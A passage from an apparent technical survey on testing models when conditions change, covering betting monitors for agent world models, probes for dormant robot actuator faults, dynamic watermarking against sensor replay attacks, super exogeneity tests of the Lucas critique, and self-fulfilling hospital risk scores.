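per step, and the capital reaches 20 after about log(20)/0.045 ≈ 67 steps. A greedier bet, paying 1/0.85 after a success and nothing after a slip, is also fair and has an expected factor of 1.12 in the real wind. But the first slip wipes out the capital for good.

The best bet compares the real probability with the nearest one in the model's range: 0.95 with 0.85 for moves to the right, and 0.55 with 0.65 for moves to the left. Each rightward move then adds 0.051 on average and each leftward move 0.021. Weighting these figures by the policy gives the detection times for a tester who already knows the wind:

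| Share of moves to the right | Average growth per step | Steps to an alarm at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.051 | 59 |
| 50% | 0.036 | 83 |
| 10% | 0.024 | 124 |
| 0% | 0.021 | 141 |

Kurečka and colleagues measure about 130 steps for an agent that chooses left 90 percent of the time, close to the 124 in the table.

A real tester has to discover the wind, and how long this takes depends on the features, the information that the betting rule uses. With the same agent on a line of 13 cells, a rule that learns each cell's probabilities separately needs about 2,100 steps, because it has to discover the same wind again in every cell. A rule that uses only the probability the model assigned to each outcome has much less to learn and needs about 1,200. A third rule also uses the positions of the cells and needs about 350, because it can learn that moves to the right are more common everywhere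 than the model predicts.

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) designed the second rule, in *Alignment Monitoring*, mainly to estimate how well a model predicts. Under some policies, it misses the model's errors. Slips occur on 5 percent of rightward moves and 45 percent of leftward moves, so if the agent chooses left and right equally often, the average is 25 percent, exactly what the middle of the model's range predicts. The table's second row shows that the data contain plenty of evidence against the model, but the rule misses it because it averages the two directions together.

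Kurečka and colleagues prove that for any valid monitor of models like these, some betting monitor raises its alarm at least as early on every possible record. Finding good bets is difficult, however. Their method starts 300 betting rules with different parameters and averages their capital, which keeps the bet fair and gradually shifts the weight to the rules that have won most.

The paper compares the methods on 925 test instances from 23 simulated environments, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each instance. Whenever the model was right, every method's false-alarm rate stayed below 5 percent. The paper measures missed errors on the 210,221 runs in which a monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm. The paper's method missed 5.0 percent of these, compared with 15.8 percent for the rule based on predicted probabilities and 21.5 percent for the one that learns each situation separately.

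In the 25 instances that involve moving on a line or grid, adding the agent's coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which the method detected the error. With the coordinates, it detected the error in 5.6 times as many runs as the rule that learns each situation separately. That rule can in principle find any error in a situation that the agent keeps revisiting, but 10,000 steps were rarely enough for this on the larger grids. The coordinates worked so well because the wind was the same everywhere. A tester who expects a different kind of error would need different features.

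## Test signals that reveal a hidden actuator fault

A robot may hardly use one of its motors in its present task. If that motor loses most of its strength, the robot works as before and its logs look the same, until somebody gives it a task that needs the motor. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such a change dormant. They define a change as dormant under the present policy if the probability distribution of everything the robot could record is the same as it would have been without the change, for every length of record up to the moment the new task arrives.

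A change to the system stays hidden whenever the policy never reaches the situations and actions that the change affects. Suppose a fault multiplies every command to a motor by g. If the policy always sends that motor a command of zero, the result is zero whatever g is. The betting tests from the last section would therefore gain no evidence of the fault. The only way to detect it is to send the idle motor a command that the task doesn't require.

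### Locating the fault, then measuring it

Nguyen and Huynh assume that at most one actuator has changed. Their procedure has a limited number of probes and must finish before anyone knows the next task. It first determines which actuator is faulty, if any, and then how much strength that actuator has left.

Each probe is a short pulse to one actuator. A world model predicts how the robot would respond if that actuator were healthy and if it had a reference fault, usually a drop to 35 percent of normal strength. Suppose the robot would move by 1 and then 2 units with a healthy actuator, and by 0.35 and 0.70 with the reference fault. It actually moves by 0.6 and 1.2. That is 0.4 and 0.8 less than the healthy prediction, or about 62 percent of the reference fault's shortfall of 0.65 and 1.3. Since the reference fault is a 65 percent loss of strength, the actuator has lost about 0.62 × 65 ≈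 40 percent.

The procedure sorts the result into one of five categories and uses only the category to update the probability that each actuator is faulty. It uses the exact size of the shortfall in a separate estimate of an actuator's remaining strength, and only if the category is more likely with a fault in that actuator than with no fault. An error in the strength estimate therefore can't affect where the procedure looks for the fault.

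To choose the next probe in the first stage, the procedure computes how much each one is expected to reduce the risk of a wrong diagnosis, weighted by how much future tasks depend on each actuator, and divides by the probe's cost. If it raises an alarm, the second stage picks the probe with the largest value of

w × (1 − E[G]²/E[G²]) / cost,

where w is the actuator's importance, G is its uncertain remaining strength and E denotes an average over that uncertainty. The term in parentheses is the error that remains after the best correction. Multiplying commands by c leaves an average squared error of E[(Gc − 1)²], which is smallest at c = E[G]/E[G²]. If G is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, the best c is 1.15 and the remaining error is 0.31. If G is certainly 0.35, a c of 2.86 removes the error completely. The second actuator is weaker on average, but there is nothing more to learn about it.

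Finally, the procedure predicts the score on each possible task and subtracts three standard deviations, which should give a lower bound that holds at least 90 percent of the time. If the bound is too low, the robot uses a fallback policy for that task.

Nguyen and Huynh tested this on six simulated robots, with one actuator reduced to 35 percent strength. They compared it with seven other ways of choosing probes.

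| Robot | Actuators that might fail | Faults detected, random probes | Best of the seven rivals | Nguyen and Huynh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 88.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5% | 33.5% | 75.0% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5% | 77.0% | 73.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5% | 32.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5% | 24.0% | 16.5% |

The robot could send one pulse every five rounds, and the new task arrived 25 rounds after the fault on average. That allowed about five pulses between the fault and the new task, too few for the humanoid's 16 actuators. In a separate test on four of the robots, the detection rate rose from 19.8 percent with two pulses after the fault to 47.5 percent with four and 68.9 percent with six.

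The strength estimate helped more consistently than the detection rate. On another set of four robots, the average score was 0.940 out of 1, against 0.799 for the best alternative. The actual score fell below the lower bound in 15.4 percent of cases, above the intended limit of 10 percent. On simulated walkers with faults whose severity was not in the calibration data, the rate was 26.7 percent.

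### How long a small signal takes

Instead of pulses, an engineer can add a small random input e, with standard deviation s, to an idle actuator at every step. If the actuator's gain differs from the model's by d, each forecast error is de plus noise of standard deviation σ. Regressing the forecast errors on e gives an estimate of d whose standard error after n steps is σ/(s√n). For d to be three times the standard error,

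n = 9σ²/(d²s²).

With σ = 1, d = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the test takes 2,500 steps. Doubling s cuts this to 625 but quadruples the variance that the signal adds. The total squared input, ns², is 225 in both cases. A stronger signal therefore gives an earlier answer but doesn't reduce the total harm if harm grows with the square of the input.

The formula also overestimates the test's power. If the alarm threshold is three standard errors, a real change of 0.2 has only a 50 percent chance of triggering the alarm after 2,500 steps. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes about 5,100 steps.

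A random signal can also separate the two tank models from the first section, which make identical predictions while the gain stays at 0.7. Their values for the strength of the action differ by 0.5. With s = 0.3, the record favors the true model by twenty to one after about 270 steps, and the variance of x rises by 9 percent. Cutting the gain to 0.4 gave the same odds in just under 100 steps but more than doubled the variance. Summed over the whole test, the random signal causes less than a quarter as much extra variance as cutting the gain.

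In Nguyen and Huynh's experiments, raising the pulse amplitude from 0.10 to 0.25 increased the score on faulty robots from 0.889 to 0.925, but raising it further to 0.35 added only 0.001.

### Actions that also gather information

The probes described so far are added to the task. In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum posed the more general problem of choosing each action both for its effect on the task and for the information it yields. He called this dual control.

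Suppose a valve's strength b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Each day's deviation is the load plus bu plus noise of standard deviation 1, where u is the control action, and the loss is the squared deviation. There is no load today, but there will be a load of 10 tomorrow. A controller that minimizes only today's loss does nothing today and learns nothing about b. Its best action tomorrow is then u = −8, which leaves a deviation of 6 or −2 and an average loss of 20, not counting noise. If it instead sets u = 2 today, the deviation is 1 or 3 and today's average loss is 5. But today's reading gives some evidence about b, which reduces tomorrow's expected loss to about 12 and the two-day total from 20 to about 17.

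Finding the exact best action is much harder than checking a given action. The controller must consider every reading that an action might produce, the best next action after each reading, and so on. With ten possible actions and ten possible readings per step, ten steps produce 10²⁰ branches. Dynamic programming merges branches that lead to the same situation and the same beliefs, but each belief is a probability distribution over models, so there are usually far too many beliefs to tabulate.

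Even the simpler problem of choosing inputs only for diagnosis takes a lot of computation. Noom, Soloviev and colleagues (2024), in *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization*, cite a case where computing the policy took 7.5 hours with only three small candidate models and three permitted inputs. Practical methods therefore look only a few steps ahead or add noise.

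### Telling similar models apart under feedback

Noom and colleagues' method keeps a probability for each candidate model. It plans inputs five steps ahead, choosing those for which the models' predictions overlap least. It then applies the first input, takes a measurement, updates the probabilities and plans again.

The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures the overlap between the models' predictions and gives an upper bound on the probability of choosing the wrong model. If two equally likely models predict normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means two standard deviations apart, the bound is 0.30 and the true error probability is 0.16. The bound is loose but fast to compute. In one experiment, choosing an input took about 26 milliseconds.

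Their demonstration under feedback uses five nearly identical models and a controller designed for one of them. With constant reference values, they could not reliably tell which model was right. Adding the designed signal raised the probability of the correct model to nearly 1 within 400 steps. At each step, the signal could shift the two references, 3 and 5, by at most 0.05 in total distance, and the outputs still approximately followed the references.

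Adapting the signal to the measurements saves time. In another simulation, without feedback control, two of the five models responded to low frequencies and three to higher ones. A signal fixed in advance had to cover one frequency range and then the other, and needed a median of 119 measurements, compared with 78 for the adaptive method. A simpler version that ignored the current model probabilities kept choosing signals to separate all five models, including those the data had practically ruled out, and often hadn't reached a decision after 400 measurements.

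As Berk's result implies, if the list of candidates leaves out the right model, the probability can still approach 1 for the closest one.

### Episodes set aside for detecting change

A system that learns by trial and error rarely repeats actions it has found to be poor, so it can miss a change that makes one of them good. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) addresses this by scheduling whole probing episodes, in which the system picks every action at random. The system uses the results only to detect change, not to train the policy.

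For each combination of situation, action and step within the episode, DARLING records the rewards and which situation came next. It runs a statistical test on each history to detect a shift in the average. Each history covers one action in one situation, so a change in how often the policy visits that situation doesn't cause a false alarm. After an alarm, the learner restarts from scratch.

DARLING schedules one probing episode in every 1/α, rounded up, where

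α = √(kSAH) / (2√T (log T)²).

S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and T the number of episodes. The count k starts at 1 and rises by one with each restart, so three restarts double the probing rate. Because α shrinks roughly as 1/√T, the total reward lost to probing grows no faster than about √T. A good learner's loss in an unchanging world also grows at about that rate.

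Regret is the reward lost compared with a policy that is always optimal for the current state of the world. With N changes, DARLING's regret is guaranteed to grow at most in proportion to √(SAH³NT), apart from logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. DARLING doesn't need N or the times of the changes as input. But random actions must reach every situation with at least some minimum probability, and the changes must be far enough apart for the histories to fill up between them.

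The second condition is very demanding. With 10 situations, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and the 50,000 episodes used in the paper's experiments, the formula gives one probing episode in about 2,600, or 20 in the whole run if there are no restarts. At each step, these 20 episodes have to cover 40 combinations of situation and action, so each combination's history averages half an observation. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their experiments violate the conditions. DARLING still earned more reward than competing methods on all ten benchmarks, which is good evidence for the method as a whole but doesn't show how many changes its probes detected.

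Its main competitor, MASTER, has no separate probes and instead tests whether rewards are lower than a good learner should get. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that even in their simplest settings, this test could not raise an alarm before about 10¹⁹ episodes.

### A private signal in the controls

Engineers also use added signals to check whether sensor readings are genuine. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, recorded 21 seconds of normal readings before each attack and replayed them in a loop during the attack. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) develops a defense against this kind of false reading.

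The plant is again x' = ax + bu + w, where w is noise with variance σ². The controller receives a reported value z, which may differ from x. If the controller computes its action from z by a known rule g(z), an attacker who controls the sensor can simulate the whole plant with invented noise and report simulated readings that have the same statistics as honest ones.

The actuator therefore adds a private random number e to each action, so that u = g(z) + e. Everyone may know the variance of e, but only the actuator knows its values. It then checks two long-run averages:

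1. The average of (z' − az − bg(z) − be)² should equal σ².
2. The average of (z' − az − bg(z))² should equal σ² + b² var e.

Let b = 1, σ² = 1 and var e = 0.09. An attacker who reports simulated data can choose the variance of the simulated noise, but no variance passes both tests.

| Readings | Test 1 (should be 1.00) | Test 2 (should be 1.09) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Simulated, noise variance 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
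| Simulated, noise variance 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Simulated, noise variance 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.09 |

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove this for every possible attack, not just simulated ones. If the readings pass both tests in the long run, the distortion the attacker adds to the apparent noise has zero average power. If the plant is also stable without control, the average squared difference between z and x is zero too.

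The second result holds only if the plant is stable. The tank from the first section is unstable, with a = 1.2. An attacker could report the true x plus an error that starts at 0.001 and grows by 20 percent per step. The plant equation predicts exactly this growth, so the readings pass both tests. After 50 steps the error is about 9, and the controller holds the reported value steady while the true value diverges.

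The tests also assume that a and b are right, so a wrong world model can trigger an alarm even when the sensors report correctly. With the wrong tank model and var e = 0.09, the second average would be 1.09, while the model predicts 1.02. Detecting that gap at three standard errors takes about 4,100 steps, whereas correlating the forecast errors directly with e takes only 400. Neither test shows whether the sensor, the actuator or the model is at fault.

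Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems*, use the correlation and show two ways the test can fail. In one example, the private signal takes two steps to reach the output, so a test that looks for it after one step passes readings that are entirely fake. In a simulated car, the model left out a steady wind, and the test could not distinguish an attack from the wind. Adding the wind to the model as another unknown solved the problem.

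Engineers have tried watermarking on real equipment, including a laboratory process control system, a transport testbed and an autonomous vehicle (Mahesh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing*). Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018, *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*) ran a Segway robot along a path and compared watermarking with three standard detectors that examine only the forecast errors. An attacker can defeat such detectors by inventing errors with the right distribution. Watermarking consistently caught attacks that the other three missed, and the robot followed its path as well as it did without the watermark.

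*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a later field test that used the signal to identify a car. Every tenth of a second, the researchers added a random number to the brake command of a self-driving Lincoln MKZ, while a second car followed about two meters behind. A roadside computer could tell which car was carrying the signal using only radar measurements of speed. The test involved no attack, but it shows that a modest signal in a real car's brakes can be detected from outside the car.

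### What probes cost, risk and miss

Probes make a working system perform worse, but how much worse depends on how well the engineer designs the signal. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) compares signals on a model of three connected tanks with pumps, a valve and a heater. Stronger signals detected more replay attacks. An optimized signal also detected more than an arbitrary one with the same performance loss, and designing the controller together with the signal improved detection further. Whether a probe is worth the performance loss depends on what an undetected fault would do, so there is no reason to test a spare pump that the plant will never use.

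Safety is harder to calculate, because a probe's effect is uncertain when there is a fault. An episode of random actions is acceptable in a video game but not in a refinery. Engineers can limit the signal's size, as Noom and colleagues do, or shape it so that its effects largely cancel. In a driving simulation, Nguyen and Huynh use brake and steering pulses that add up to zero over 16 steps, but they start each pulse from a saved state of the simulator, which no real robot can do. A tighter limit on the signal's size also makes the test longer. Halving s in the earlier example raises the length from 2,500 steps to 10,000, and the fault remains undetected during that time.

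Probes also test only what they excite, so Nguyen and Huynh use them where future tasks need them most. When they made one rare task far more important than the rest, their method still scored 0.914, compared with 0.822 for the best competing method. The method requires a list of possible tasks and assumes a single fault, so it doesn't cover two actuators failing together.

The size of the probe matters, as does its target. The method assumes that the response shrinks in proportion to the lost strength. On a simulated battery pack, where the response levels off and depends on the charge, using the size of the response made the estimates worse. A motor that responds perfectly to small commands but can deliver only half its full force would pass every test that uses only small commands. Finding that fault requires commanding full force, preferably with the machine out of service.

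## Economic relations tested across changes in monetary policy

A central bank can't vary interest rates at random to test a forecasting model, but its occasional changes of policy can serve as tests. If a relation that economists estimated before a change still holds afterwards, it has passed a test that data from a single policy can't provide, however much of it there is.

Suppose firms' investment depends mainly on the interest rate they expect over the coming years. It falls by 4 for each percentage point on the expected rate rᵉ. It falls by only 1 for each point by which the current rate r exceeds that expectation, because firms regard a surprise as temporary. Then

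I = 100 − 4rᵉ − (r − rᵉ) + noise = 100 − 3rᵉ − r + noise.

While the bank keeps the rate near 5 percent and firms expect 5 percent, the data fit I = 85 − r. An economist who used this relation to assess a lasting rise to 8 percent would forecast investment of 77. But once firms expect 8 percent, investment is 68 and the new data fit I = 76 − r.

Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 against the economic models that governments then used to compare policies. People's decisions depend on their expectations, which depend on the policy. *Policy implications of the Lucas Critique empirically tested along the global financial crisis* (Karimova, Simsek and Orhan, 2020) quotes his conclusion that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models." The self-confirming central bank never observes such an alteration because it never changes its plan.

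The Lucas critique explains why a relation might break when policy changes, but it doesn't establish that any particular relation does. Karimova and colleagues point out that Lucas and Thomas Sargent themselves called that an empirical question.

### A claim that data can refute

In 1983, Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard made the question testable by defining a property they named super exogeneity. The definition distinguishes the parameters of the relation under test (such as 85 and −1) from those that govern the policy variable (such as its average). A policy variable is super exogenous if, first, the relation is enough to estimate the effect of interest without a separate model of how policy behaves, and second, the relation's parameters stay the same when the policy variable's parameters change, for every change in some stated class. The class has to be limited because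 no relation holds under every conceivable change.

Let y be the outcome, z the policy variable and μ the value of z that people expect. If y responds to the expected value with strength β and to surprises with strength γ, then

y = constant + γz + (β − γ)μ + noise.

When β equals γ, μ drops out of the relation, which then stays the same however μ changes. In the investment example, β is −4 and γ is −1, so each one-point rise in the expected rate lowers the intercept by 3.

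### Finding the policy shifts first

Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, test for this property in two stages. They first model the policy variable from past data and find the dates when it departed from that model. They then check whether those dates also matter in the relation under test.

To find the dates when policy shifted, the analyst gives every observation its own indicator, a variable that equals 1 on that date and 0 on all others. A regression can't estimate 100 indicators from 100 observations at once, so in the simplest version the analyst includes half of them, notes which are significant, does the same with the other half, and then tests the significant indicators from both halves together. At a 1 percent significance level, about one indicator in 100 is kept by chance. The analyst doesn't need to know beforehand how often policy shifted or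 by how much.

The second stage adds the surviving indicators to the relation under test and applies an F-test, which checks whether their coefficients are jointly zero. If the relation is invariant, it already accounts for the policy variable's behavior on the indicators' dates, so the indicators should add nothing. In simulations where the policy variable's average or variance changed sharply but the relation held, the false-alarm rate stayed close to its intended level or slightly below it, so a change in occupancy alone didn't make false alarms more common.

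The test's power depends heavily on the size of the policy shift. In one set of simulations, the outcome responds to surprises with strength 2 and to the expected value with strength 1.5. The policy changes for the last 20 of 100 observations, and the intended false-alarm rate is 2.5 percent.

| Policy shift, in standard deviations | Failure detected, dates found automatically | Failure detected, dates known |
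|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 43.4% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 94.9% | 98.8% |

When the shift is one standard deviation, the automatic test detects the failure no more often than it raises false alarms, because the first stage misses most of the dates. It detects the failure 95 percent of the time when the shift is three standard deviations and 50 of the 300 observations come after it.

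Part of the loss of power comes from using a separate indicator for each quarter of a shift that lasts for years. Econometricians later replaced these indicators with steps, each equal to 1 up to some date and 0 afterwards, so that one step can represent a lasting shift. In simulations, the test with steps has nearly as much power as one in which the dates are known, except when the shift is small.

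### Reading the dates

An analyst can also search for breaks in the relation itself and compare their dates with those of the policy shifts.

| Policy variable | Relation under test | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Holds | Supports invariance to shifts of this kind |
| Shifts | Breaks at about the same time | Suggests dependence on policy |
| Steady | Breaks | Suggests an exogenous change |
| Steady | Holds | Leaves invariance untested |

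Hendry and Santos apply both methods to the demand for money in the United Kingdom from 1964 to 1989, or how much people held in cash and bank deposits given their spending, inflation and interest rates. The first stage found ten dates on which one of these three variables shifted. Adding all ten to the money-demand relation made no significant difference. With a looser threshold, the first stage kept 37 dates and the test narrowly rejected invariance at the 5 percent level, though so many indicators left few observations to estimate the rest of the relation.

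The money-demand relation had five breaks. Two fell in the quarters when Britain began and completed its switch to decimal currency, and another fell during the first oil crisis. Only the break in the second quarter of 1973, when Britain introduced value-added tax, matched a date from the first stage. If ten dates and five dates fell at random among 100 quarters, at least one pair would match about 40 percent of the time, so this match is weak evidence of dependence. None of the interest rate's four shifts matched a break in money demand, although each moved the rate by more than three percentage points within a quarter.

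Requiring a break in an economic relation to fall in the same quarter as a policy shift may be too strict, because people can take time to notice a new policy. But if we also count breaks in the three quarters after each shift, ten shifts cover up to 40 of the 100 quarters, so matches are weak evidence unless they happen repeatedly.

Econometricians who tested a model of US money demand in the early 1990s also concluded that the Lucas critique did not apply to it. Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, offers an explanation for such results. Economies undergo sudden shifts that nobody foresees, and elaborate forecasts fail badly when they do. Sensible people may therefore use robust rules, such as expecting next quarter's value to equal this quarter's, and they have no reason to change such a rule when policy changes. If firms in the investment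 example expect last quarter's rate to continue, then

I = 100 − 3 × (last quarter's rate) − r + noise,

which contains no policy parameter. An economist who includes last quarter's rate has a relation that survives a change of policy, even though firms still act on expectations. The disagreement with Lucas is therefore partly about whether people revise the way they forecast when policy changes, which tests like these address only indirectly.

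### Failures that the tests missed

Passing the test supports a relation only if the test would probably have detected a failure. Hendry shows that many failures are hard to detect. He simulates two variables that each depend on the previous values of both, and reverses the sign of three of the four coefficients halfway through a record of 120 periods. The variables' averages stay at zero, and a standard break test detects the change in fewer than 25 percent of runs, even with the critical values for a known break date. Hendry and Santos find that tests detect a shift in the intercepts of five error standard deviations almost every time, even if it lasts only one period.

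A central bank can start to react more strongly to inflation without changing any long-run average. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, simulate such a change. In the first period, the bank eventually raises its interest rate by 0.4 points for each point of inflation. In the second, it raises the rate by 1.5 points and also responds more to output. Households and firms keep the same preferences and technology, but they base their expectations on the current policy. Lubik and Surico then fit equations that predict output and inflation from past data, as many forecasting models do. These equations change with the policy, so a good test should reject the hypothesis that they are stable.

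The stronger policy also calms the simulated economy. The typical error of the inflation equation falls from 1.55 to 0.65. The usual break test, the Chow test, assumes one error size for both periods. Averaged over 82 quarters of the first and 61 of the second, that size is about 1.25, nearly twice the true figure for the second period. The test therefore treats the second-period estimates as much less certain than they are. Lubik and Surico correct this by scaling each period's data by its own error size. Over 20,000 repetitions with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the tests detected a break this often:

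| Equation | Usual test | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| Interest rate | 91% | 94% |

The usual test nearly always detects the change of policy and nearly always misses its effect on the other two equations. An economist relying on it would wrongly conclude that those two relations were invariant. Even the corrected test misses most failures in the output equation, and doubling the length of the record barely helps. For the inflation equation, records of 150 quarters per period raise the corrected test's power to 78 percent. The correction matters less when the change of policy is milder. If the policy response to inflation rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the correction raises the detection rate for the inflation equation from 10 to 23 percent.

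On actual US data from 1960 to 2005, the usual test detected no break in the equations for output or inflation, while the corrected test detected a break in the equations for output, inflation and the interest rate. The estimated dates are the third quarter of 1980 for the interest rate, the second quarter of 1981 for inflation and the second quarter of 1983 for output. The break in the interest rate equation, which represents policy, comes first, as expected if the other two were reactions to the tougher anti-inflation policy of Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve.

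These results undermine many earlier findings of stability in output and inflation equations, because a test with 3 to 9 percent power would probably have passed those equations even if they were unstable. The British money-demand result is more reliable because it is based on large shifts in level, which are easier to detect.

### Using invariance to look for causes

In 2016, Jonas Peters and co-workers introduced invariant causal prediction, a method for estimating which variables cause an outcome that requires data from several known environments, such as countries, periods or policy regimes. For each set of candidate variables, the analyst fits one relation to all the data and tests whether its errors have the same distribution in every environment. The estimated causes are the variables that belong to every set that passes this test.

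In the investment example, the current interest rate alone fails this test, because the intercept is 85 under one policy and 76 under the other. If the bank announces a target rate and firms believe it, the current rate and the target pass together, because investment is 100 − 3 × target − r under both policies. The method requires that the environments don't change the outcome's own mechanism, and it can return no causes if the environments differ too little.

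*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) uses an off-policy test to address a further difficulty with logs of a system's own actions. Suppose doctors in two countries choose between drugs A and B. An unrecorded genetic factor U, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adds to a patient's outcome under drug A and subtracts from it under drug B. Apart from U, the drugs work equally well. A lab reading equals U plus noise in the first country and −U plus noise in the second, with noise that has the same spread as U. In both countries, doctors give drug A to 90 percent of patients with a positive reading and 10 percent of the others.

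The average outcome is then 0.45 above the baseline in the first country and 0.45 below it in the second. The gap arises because doctors rely on a reading that means different things in the two countries, although a direct comparison suggests that the drugs themselves work differently. If doctors tossed a coin instead, the averages would be equal.

The off-policy test reconstructs the coin-toss data from the existing records. It weights each record by

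(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy).

A patient who received the usual drug for their reading gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and one who received the other drug gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The analyst draws a new sample using these weights, fits the relation and compares its errors across countries. The gap disappears, except for differences due to chance. This works only if the old policy took each action at least some of the time, so it can't be used on the tank's log, which was recorded at a fixed gain.

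Saengkyongam and colleagues simulate a similar system with two observed variables, in which the connection between one variable and a hidden factor changes. Of the four possible sets of variables, including the empty set, only the one containing the other variable alone is invariant. They ran the test 500 times at each of five sample sizes from 1,000 to 81,000 records. It accepted the invariant set at a high rate at every size and accepted the other sets less often as the sample grew. Spreading the same number of records over more environments increased the test's power. Studies of monetary policy rarely have this much data, since 1,000 quarterly observations would take 250 years to collect.

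A separate simulation compared two policies, both trained on 10,000 records, in new environments. The policy that used only the invariant variable had a limited worst-case loss. The one that used both variables could do much worse in environments unlike those it was trained on.

The test assumes that the old policy chose actions using only recorded variables. It also assumes that a relation that is invariant in the observed environments stays invariant in new ones, and that it doesn't look invariant only because several changes cancel out.

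For monetary policy, the most restrictive assumption is that an action has the same effect in the same circumstances under any policy. According to the Lucas critique, this assumption fails because expectations change with the policy. Weighting old data to imitate a new interest-rate rule changes how often each rate appears, but firms in those data still expected the old rule. The weighted data therefore can't be used to predict how investment will respond once firms expect the new one. An economist can compare periods before and after a real policy change as separate environments, but only after the change has happened.

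### When one event changes both policy and the relation

Central banks usually change policy because something has happened in the economy. Suppose an oil shock pushes up inflation, and the bank responds by raising its rate from 5 to 8 percent. Firms care only about the current rate, so their investment would normally follow I = 85 − r under any policy. But expensive energy lowers investment by 9 at every rate, so the data now fit I = 76 − r. This is the same break, on the same date, as when firms adjusted their expectations to the new policy. A super exogeneity test rejects in both cases, and a larger sample from the same two periods wouldn't help distinguish them.

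In response to the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve cut its target rate from 5.25 percent in September 2007 to almost zero in December 2008, then bought assets on an unprecedented scale. Karimova and colleagues test a model of US money demand across this change, using quarterly data from 1990 to 2015. They reject super exogeneity and conclude that the Lucas critique applies. But the crisis that led the Federal Reserve to act could also have made people want to hold more money under any policy. The rejection is therefore good evidence that the relation broke down, but much weaker evidence that the new policy was the cause.

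It is also uncertain whether monetary policy caused the breaks of the early 1980s, because the Federal Reserve was responding to high inflation and the economy may have become calmer for other reasons. Lubik and Surico examine one alternative, that outside shocks became smaller. In their simulations, smaller shocks reproduce the drop in volatility but leave the persistence of inflation (how strongly it carries over from quarter to quarter) at about 0.3. The change in policy lowers persistence from 0.69 to 0.29, which is closer to the large fall in US data. This favors policy as the cause, provided their model of the economy is roughly right.

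A common cause is the main concern when a test rejects a relation, but it is less of a problem when the relation holds. If an oil shock and a change of policy both affected investment, their effects would have to cancel for the relation to look unchanged. The main concern about a pass is therefore that the test had too little power to detect a change.

Policy changes give better evidence when their cause is known and comes from outside the economy being studied. A country that ties its currency to another's has to follow the other country's interest rate, whatever the state of its own economy. If the rate rises from 5 to 8 percent because of a boom abroad, and the investment relation at home drops by 9, an oil shock can no longer explain the drop. The analyst still has to check that the boom didn't affect investment in some other way, for instance by raising exports.

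Several such shifts of different sizes would be stronger evidence than one. If investment depends on the expected rate as in the example, a lasting rise of 3 points should lower the intercept by 9, and a later cut of 2 points should raise it by 6. To produce the same results, an unrelated cause would have to match the date, direction and size of the change each time.

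## Hospital risk scores that make their own predictions come true

When a hospital uses a risk score, the model under test itself changes the policy, whereas in monetary policy an outside event can change both the policy and the relation under test. Doctors decide whom to treat partly by the predicted risk, the treatment affects the outcome, and the hospital later uses the recorded outcome to check the score. Such scores are common. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71 percent of US acute care hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024.

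*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In the paper, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the distribution D is the same whichever model is deployed.

In a hospital, D(θ) can change while the mechanism stays the same. Patients respond to treatment as before, but different patients receive it. A score that predicts from a patient's features alone doesn't account for treatment, so a change in who gets treated looks like a change in the disease.

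### A better score and worse outcomes

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A medical center wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, then reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are those it would have helped.

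Suppose that when everyone is treated, half the patients have a 60 percent risk of a bad outcome and the other half have a 30 percent risk. Because of the score, doctors withhold treatment from the first group, which raises that group's risk to 80 percent. Medical researchers often judge a score by its discrimination, measured by the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a bad outcome had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one, with ties counting half.

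With 100 patients in each group, there are 90 bad outcomes and 110 good ones before deployment, which makes 9,900 pairs of one bad and one good outcome. The score ranks 60 × 70 = 4,200 pairs correctly and ties on 4,500, so the AUC is (4,200 + 2,250)/9,900 ≈ 0.65. After deployment, it ranks 80 × 70 = 5,600 correctly and ties on 3,700, so the AUC is about 0.75. The AUC rises because 20 more of the 100 high-risk patients have a bad outcome.

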